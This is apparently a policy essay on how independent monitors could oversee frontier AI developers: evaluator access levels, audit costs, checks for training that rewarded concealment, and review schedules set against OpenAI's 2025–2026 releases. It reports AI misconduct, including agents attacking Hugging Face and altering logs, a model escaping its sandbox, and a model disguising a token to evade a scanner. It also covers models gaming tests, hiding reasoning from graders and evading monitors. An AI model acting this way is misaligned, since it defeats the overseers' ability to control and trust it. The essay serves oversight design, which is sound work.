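Some tests are too large for a monitor to repeat. In 2025 OpenAI trained one of its open-weight models, gpt-oss, towards dangerous abilities to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major labs could have run that experiment, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead, and changed its procedure in response to their advice. A monitor might have to accept this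 kind of review for the most expensive tests, though the review depends on the company disclosing every run.

Reviewing training decisions takes the widest mix of expertise. In the earlier example of agents reaching the internet during a training run, a lawyer can reconstruct from messages who knew and what they said. A security specialist can work out from network records what the agents reached, which the engineers may not have known. A machine-learning engineer has to judge whether a patch was likely to work and how much training the company would have lost by returning to a checkpoint saved before the leak. The finished model's weights would help very little, because the dispute is about what people knew that week.

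Lawyers are most useful for reviewing release decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking whether any release went ahead despite unresolved written safety concerns, and whether the company's safety framework has ever stopped or changed a decision. If it hasn't after several releases, the framework may be a formality. The paper is about internal auditors, but a monitor could use the same checks.

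The monitor needs a security specialist to check that the company released the model it tested. The specialist computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if even one weight does, and compares the two. The specialist can do this on the company's own machines. A match does not prove that users get the system the company tested, because the filters, tools and settings around the model may have changed.

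### From querying a model to holding its weights

The most basic access, called black-box access, lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its answers. This is enough to find abilities the model shows readily, but the evaluator may never try the prompt that would bring out a rarer one.

Reading the chain of thought as well can help an evaluator tell whether a model could not do a task or chose not to, but only if the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

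With somewhat deeper access, an evaluator can see the probabilities the model assigns to next tokens. Suppose a model has a 0.3% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 74% chance (0.997^100) of never seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities would find it in a single query. This helps much less with long tasks such as breaking into a network, where success depends on thousands of tokens.

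Fine-tuning access lets the evaluator train the model a little further on chosen examples and test it again. If a model that failed a test passes it after very little extra training, it probably already had most of the ability. This matters most if customers will be able to retrain the model themselves.

An evaluator who holds the weights can do all of this and also examine the model's internal calculations as it works, which engineers call white-box access. This can help uncover a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that some backdoors would be very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator with all the training data. White-box access could also help show whether a model behaves well only because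 it has recognised a test. But an evaluator can examine the calculations through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company does not have to hand over a copy even for these questions.

A monitor needs some access to the actual model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the same data and training code can produce models that behave differently, so only tests of the specific model can establish how it behaves. It also recommends examining the developer's process and reasoning, because a trained model reveals little about either.

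*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* suggests how much access to a model's training data and weights can help a monitor. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the programs that score models' answers, then asked four teams to identify the objective. The three teams with access to the training data and weights succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The result doesn't show whether the data or the weights helped more, though one of the methods was searching the training data for keywords. The teams also knew there was something to find, which a monitor usually wouldn't.

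### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outsiders who test models for dangerous abilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | What a reviewer can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Querying, chain of thought, checkpoints, versions without safety training | Topics in the training data, the company's statements about its own tests, how its safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
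| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Adds a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of its abilities and of how well its safeguards hold up |
| AL3 | Adds internal calculations and full access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the risk, and whether the company's reported results are right |

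They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a proprietary model. Evaluators also often had little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

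These levels would work well for judging evaluations but poorly for judging training decisions, because even AL3 excludes staff messages, reward definitions and records of who decided to continue a run. An order granting a monitor only "AL3 access" would leave out much of what the monitor needed.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole company as well as individual models. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The table uses the paper's rough cost estimates.

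| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What they would miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; querying and a limited set of documents | Obvious gaps in safety, and abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews | Careless practice and cherry-picked results in the areas they sample | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
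| AAL-3 | Years; all systems and relevant messages, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

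After an AAL-1 audit, a reviewer could report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the reviewer could say that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff had followed the release procedure for that model. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-2 does not suit a monitor well, because its auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A monitor should not assume this, since prosecutors often appoint monitors after a company has admitted deceiving a regulator, as Boeing and Toyota did.

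A court order could immediately grant many of the rights in AAL-3, including interviews with any relevant employee and continuing access to safety messages. But it could not supply the technology AAL-3 relies on to keep records of computing use reliable enough to expose a hidden training run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 at best. They also say someone other than the audited company should pay for it, which rules out the usual practice of having the monitored company pay.

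Their estimates may be low for work that involves reading many agent records. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing alone, which is within the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit.

### Objections to deep access

Developers worry most about theft of a model's weights, which can be worth many millions of dollars. Someone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access increases the risk, since an evaluator who can see enough of a model's internal calculations might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

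Gomez and colleagues propose leaving the weights on the company's servers and letting evaluators work through a restricted interface. For the most sensitive material, they describe a clean room with no outside network, no copying and a log of everything the evaluator does. Companies considering an acquisition use similar arrangements to examine the other company's secrets before the deal closes.

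A clean room also lets the developer see what the evaluator is testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that this problem gets too little attention. If the developer's staff can see an evaluator's private test questions, the questions may end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and that model will then score well without being any safer. The developer could also find out which decision the monitor was investigating. A court could reduce the problem by having a neutral custodian keep the logs and release them to the developer only if there were signs of theft.

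One newer method is to run the evaluator's test on the company's model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, so that neither party sees the other's material. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a score came from a particular model without revealing its weights. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure enclaves with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say these methods need to become more efficient at large scale, so a monitor appointed now would probably work in a locked room.

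A separate objection is that an evaluator could learn trade secrets without taking a file. Token probabilities, for example, can reveal a model's size and some of its design. Companies already decide which insiders may see such details. Anthropic withheld some of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview from the public, for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse, but showed the withheld text to an internal stress-testing team. A monitor could read the full version on the same terms.

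Neither a clean room nor a secure enclave would help with legal privilege. US courts generally hold that privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so training logs that engineers kept in the ordinary course of work should remain available. Where privilege covers the developer's own investigation of an incident, an order could require the developer to write a separate technical account and to list each document it withholds and why. The monitor's engineers could then reconstruct what happened from the logs, though they would be repeating work the developer had already done.

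Evaluators take some of what they learn with them when they change jobs. After months inside one developer, an engineer would know which ideas had failed there, and could save a rival a lot of time without revealing any documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, but recognise that strict rules could leave too few qualified people. They suggest that recent employees of a developer could work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors, but should not lead the audit. Giving each expert only part of the material limits what any one person can take away. It also makes it more likely that nobody will connect two pieces of evidence, so the lead engineer would need to see everything.

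The last complaint is that helping outsiders takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company appoint one person to handle evaluators' requests. That would save time, but the monitor should still be able to approach engineers directly, because otherwise the company could control what the monitor hears.

### Testing whether training rewarded concealment

Training could have accidentally rewarded a model for concealing its behaviour, even if the developer assures prosecutors that it did not. If the grader used in reinforcement learning can read the model's chain of thought and gives lower scores for alarming passages, the model may learn to leave those passages out while behaving as before.

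Both Anthropic and OpenAI have mistakenly let graders see their models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that one error at Anthropic affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and went unnoticed through two earlier models. OpenAI found similar errors in several of its own models.

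A lawyer would first establish what the company claimed, and about which model and training run, and have a responsible executive sign the claim. The lawyer would also find out whether the company had a rule against grading the chain of thought and whether staff knew about it. Redwood Research attributes an earlier case at Anthropic, involving Claude Opus 4, to unclear priorities about whether to avoid this kind of training. Interviews and policy documents would be enough to discover that kind of problem.

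Next, a security specialist would check that the records were complete by comparing the list of training jobs with records of chip use. A job that used thousands of chips but wasn't on the list would need an explanation. The specialist would also look for signs that a person or AI agent had altered the logs, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

The machine-learning engineer would then check each grader's code to see whether its input included the chain of thought. Code can be misleading, so the engineer would also change only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and see whether the score changed. OpenAI found its errors with an automated scanner, which the engineer could test by planting a faulty grader in a copy of the system.

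A statistician would decide how many attempts to inspect. If a fault affects 8% of them, a random sample of 100 would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries (0.92^100). Redwood Research estimates that noticing the Anthropic error should have taken a few hours of work. An earlier fault at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of attempts, and a 95% chance of catching a fault at that rate would require a random sample of about 30,000. That fault also occurred mostly near the end of training, when it may have had more influence on the finished model, so the statistician should sample that period more heavily.

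If the team found a fault, the engineer would test whether it had changed the model. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found little difference in their scores. It also measured how informative the model's reasoning was at different stages of training, and found little change. As a further check, it repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released many of OpenAI's tests of this kind, so a monitor's engineer could run them independently.

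The statistician would have to work out how large an effect these checks could have missed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised only those. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so the penalty would have applied to 0.0015% of them. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) If the training involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, that share would be 150 million tokens. The model might have learned to stop mentioning its aims while OpenAI's general measure hardly moved.

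The reviewer could not settle the question without knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which is commercially sensitive. A monitor could demand the figure and keep it confidential.

Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. It put the chance that the model had learned to hide troubling aims or something similar at perhaps 3%. It added that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. A monitor appointed after a fraud would have to read the evidence with that suspicion. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason.

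The lawyer would write the finding with the statistician, because its wording has to match the evidence. They might say that graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of attempts, and that the team found no large effect but could not rule out a small one. The company's unqualified assurance to prosecutors would then be misleading, and the lawyer would need to find out whether anyone knew about the faulty graders when the executive signed it.

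## One year of model releases set against four review schedules

A monitor with good access and the right experts could still act too late. Suppose a court had appointed one at OpenAI on 1 October 2025, with the first annual report due on 30 September 2026. In those twelve months OpenAI released a major model about once a month, its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it paused some of its training. The public dates of these events show how long each would have gone unreviewed under annual reports, quarterly reports, reviews triggered by the event itself, or monitoring by staff working inside the company.

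### The release calendar

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, a record of changes to its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. The table covers new general-purpose and coding models. Models released together share a row. It leaves out image and voice models, minor updates, and models open only to approved specialists. The quarterly reports are due on the last day of March, June, September and December.

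| Release | Date | Days until annual report | Days until quarterly report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 October 2025 | 359 | 86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November | 321 | 48 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4 December | 300 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December | 293 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 14 January 2026 | 259 | 76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 24 February | 218 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 209 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 160 | 68 |
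| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 27 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 187 | 42 |

Some of these waits are understated because OpenAI's own products can get a model before the API does. GPT-5.3-Codex shipped in early February, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*, weeks before its API date. 9to5Google's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.5 with improved contextual understanding, Plus and up* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 reached ChatGPT on 23 April. That day OpenAI said the API required different safeguards, and it released the model there the next day.

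The last rows are unrealistic in another way, since nobody can review a model in one day. If the monitor stopped collecting evidence 30 days before each report, all three September releases would have to wait for the following year's annual report. GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated as a Critical cybersecurity risk, would wait 392 days. The average wait would rise to 278 days for annual reports and 88 for quarterly ones. The quarterly average more than doubles because half of the year's releases came in the last 30 days of a quarter.

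An annual report would often describe models that OpenAI had already replaced. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5's retirement from ChatGPT on 14 October, 174 days after its launch, and planned to drop GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December, 167 days after its launch. A model launched just after one annual report could leave ChatGPT months before the next, though it might remain available through the API, as GPT-5.5 did.

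A calendar of named models also leaves out a lot. The log has seven more entries between February and August for changes to the model behind ChatGPT's everyday answers. On 7 August OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for tasks such as penetration testing, to approved defenders. It's not on the list because few people could use it, but a safety monitor might care about it more than about GPT-5.2-Codex. On 29 September OpenAI added a section on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model. Dots put an existing model to a new use, so a monitor who watched only for new models would have missed them.

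### The summer's incidents and pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had also found that Astra might pose a Critical cybersecurity risk.

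In the next table, the figures for event-triggered reviews assume that a review takes 28 days, the time METR took from agreeing terms with OpenAI to publishing its account of the attack. They also assume that nothing connected with the attack triggered a review until OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. The figures for resident staff are the days until the next working day, when someone on site could first have asked about the event.

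| Event | Date in 2026 | Annual | Quarterly | Event-triggered | Resident staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents start using a message board | 12 May | 141 | 49 | 98 | 0 |
| Staff advise that the hacking test can continue | 27 June | 95 | 3 | 52 | 2 |
| Agents crash an internal server | 4 July | 88 | 88 | 45 | 2 |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 81 | 81 | 38 | 2 |
| OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical abilities in Astra | 7 August | 54 | 54 | 28 | 0 |
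| OpenAI announces the two-week pause | 18 August | 43 | 43 | 28 | 0 |
| OpenAI restarts its large training run | 28 August | 33 | 33 | 28 | 0 |

The 81-day wait between the attack and the next annual report depends on when the monitor started. A monitor appointed on 1 July 2025 would have reported on 30 June 2026, and its next report would have come 354 days after the attack. For events at random times, the average wait is half the reporting interval, which is about six months for annual reports and six weeks for quarterly ones.

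In the case of the message board, the quarterly report would have come sooner than the triggered review. The report was due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. But the reviewers would have had to find the board and understand it, and the OpenAI team that noticed it in May did not understand it.

Resident staff do best in the table partly because the table shows only when they could have asked, not whether they would have. Three of the dates, 27 June, 4 July and 11 July, were Saturdays. Staff working office hours could have heard about the crashed server on Monday 6 July, one day before OpenAI resumed the hacking tests. They would have returned on 13 July to an attack that had gone on all weekend.

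OpenAI's newer monitoring system is faster than any of the four schedules. OpenAI aims for it to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A court could require OpenAI to page the independent monitor's staff at the same time. They would still miss whatever the software missed, and OpenAI found in adversarial tests that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when told to carry out sabotage.

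### How long outside testers have had

Developers' system cards and evaluators' reports sometimes give the time outsiders had to test a model before release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these figures with help from an AI model and quoted the source for each.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
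| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
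| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The median test length is eight days. The European code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks, and only the GPT-5 test came close. The list may not be typical because it leaves out tests of undisclosed length. It covers only two of the twelve OpenAI releases in the calendar.

A testing period can be too short for a formal assessment. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the launch. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, so it did not give one.

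### Staff-weeks for a year of releases

The documented figures give the length of a test but rarely the number of testers, so estimating the workload means assuming a team size. Suppose the monitor assigns two machine-learning engineers, a security specialist and a biologist to each release. All four work for the whole test and then spend a week writing up the results. A full-time employee works about 46 weeks a year.

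| Length of test | Staff-weeks per release | Staff-weeks for 12 releases | Full-time staff needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 8 | 96 | 2.1 |
| Two weeks | 12 | 144 | 3.1 |
| Four weeks (20 business days) | 20 | 240 | 5.2 |

Not every release needs the same effort. If the monitor spent four weeks testing each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and one week on each of the others, the work would take 168 staff-weeks. A team of four may be too small. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, used more than 70 experts over several weeks to attack GPT-5 before its release.

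Averages don't show the busy periods. If every test took four weeks and ended on launch day, the tests of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol would all have been under way at the start of September. The monitor would have needed twelve testers at once, a few days after the investigation of the Hugging Face attack ended. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can spread their experts across several developers, which would help even out the work. A monitor with one company to watch could do so only by hiring a testing group for the busy weeks.

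Incidents could take almost as much time as releases. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack over four weeks, which would be 12 staff-weeks if they worked on it full time. OpenAI told California of more than 80 losses of control, over a period it has not made public. If all of them fell in one year, each took a day to assess, and one in ten needed an investigation of the same size, they would take 112 staff-weeks, on top of the release reviews. Loss-of-control cases may vary too much in seriousness for this to be more than a rough guide.

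### The case for annual reviews

An annual review by six people working for ten weeks would take 60 staff-weeks, while six residents would use 276 in a year. At $1,000 an hour for a 40-hour week, the review would cost $2.4 million and the residents about $11 million, before computing costs. Most of the saving comes from not testing models, because two-week tests of five releases by the same six people would take all 60 staff-weeks.

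An annual review suits matters that change slowly and take a long time to judge, such as whether the Safety and Security Committee has its own staff, whether employees feel able to object to a launch, and whether executives have ever delayed a launch because an employee objected. More frequent reports on culture would mostly repeat each other, and employees would tire of the interviews.

Annual reviews also suit follow-up. In August OpenAI promised stronger isolation for its test environments, better security logs and wider monitoring. A report on 30 September could have confirmed that these measures existed, but OpenAI had announced them only six weeks earlier. A check a year later would be more useful, because staff would have had time to grant exceptions and switch measures off to save money. They would have a reason to do so, since OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20%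 to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Very little of this argument applies to release and training decisions. By 30 September 2026, OpenAI had made all twelve releases and restarted its largest training run, so the monitor could only have commented on what the company should do next time.

### The case for triggers

An agreement could require a finished review before each launch, so that no released model would still be waiting for one. OpenAI has already accepted such a delay. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the model's release to a limited group on 26 June, and OpenAI opened it to everyone on 9 July. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available* reports that US government safety concerns were behind the limited preview. Those 13 days would have been long enough for most of the outside tests listed above, but they were less than half the European benchmark.

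One objection is that the company decides when most triggers are met. OpenAI made that decision quickly in August. After a few days of tests on Astra, its staff concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and the company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

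That is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes act against its commercial interest. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's judgment is reliable, because six weeks earlier its staff had looked at suspicious activity in the hacking test and let it continue. The company may have responded differently because a benchmark score is easier to recognise than an agent doing something nobody had thought to test for.

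The other objection is that release triggers miss internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that staff were using internally. Staff told it to post the results of a programming exercise only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the exercise's instructions asked. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

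In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the same model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, describing this in its written reasoning as a way to get around the scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught any of this behaviour. The company paused the model, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access several weeks before it published the account on 20 July. A monitor whose reviews began with public releases would have had no part in the decision to restore access.

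Reviews triggered by dangerous abilities would also have left a gap. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside assessments become particularly valuable for models near or past a capability threshold. In February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity, and in August it found signs of the Critical level. A monitor called in only when a model reached a new level would have reviewed one model five months before the attack and another about four weeks after it. The UK AI Security Institute suggests broader triggers, including a model beating the previous best on general benchmarks during training, a major new tool or feature after release, and an outside advance that lets users get more out of an existing model. The monitor could watch for the last two without waiting for the company to report them.

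The summer's events also suggest two review triggers that a company would find hard to overlook, because each involves a deliberate decision. The first is a model's internal launch. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before most of its staff can use them as coding agents, so an agreement could have the monitor review the results before that launch. The second is the restart of a paused training run. On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest run after deciding for itself that the new safeguards were in place. If the monitor had needed to report first, its engineers could have tested the sandboxes during the pause, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to let them in quickly.
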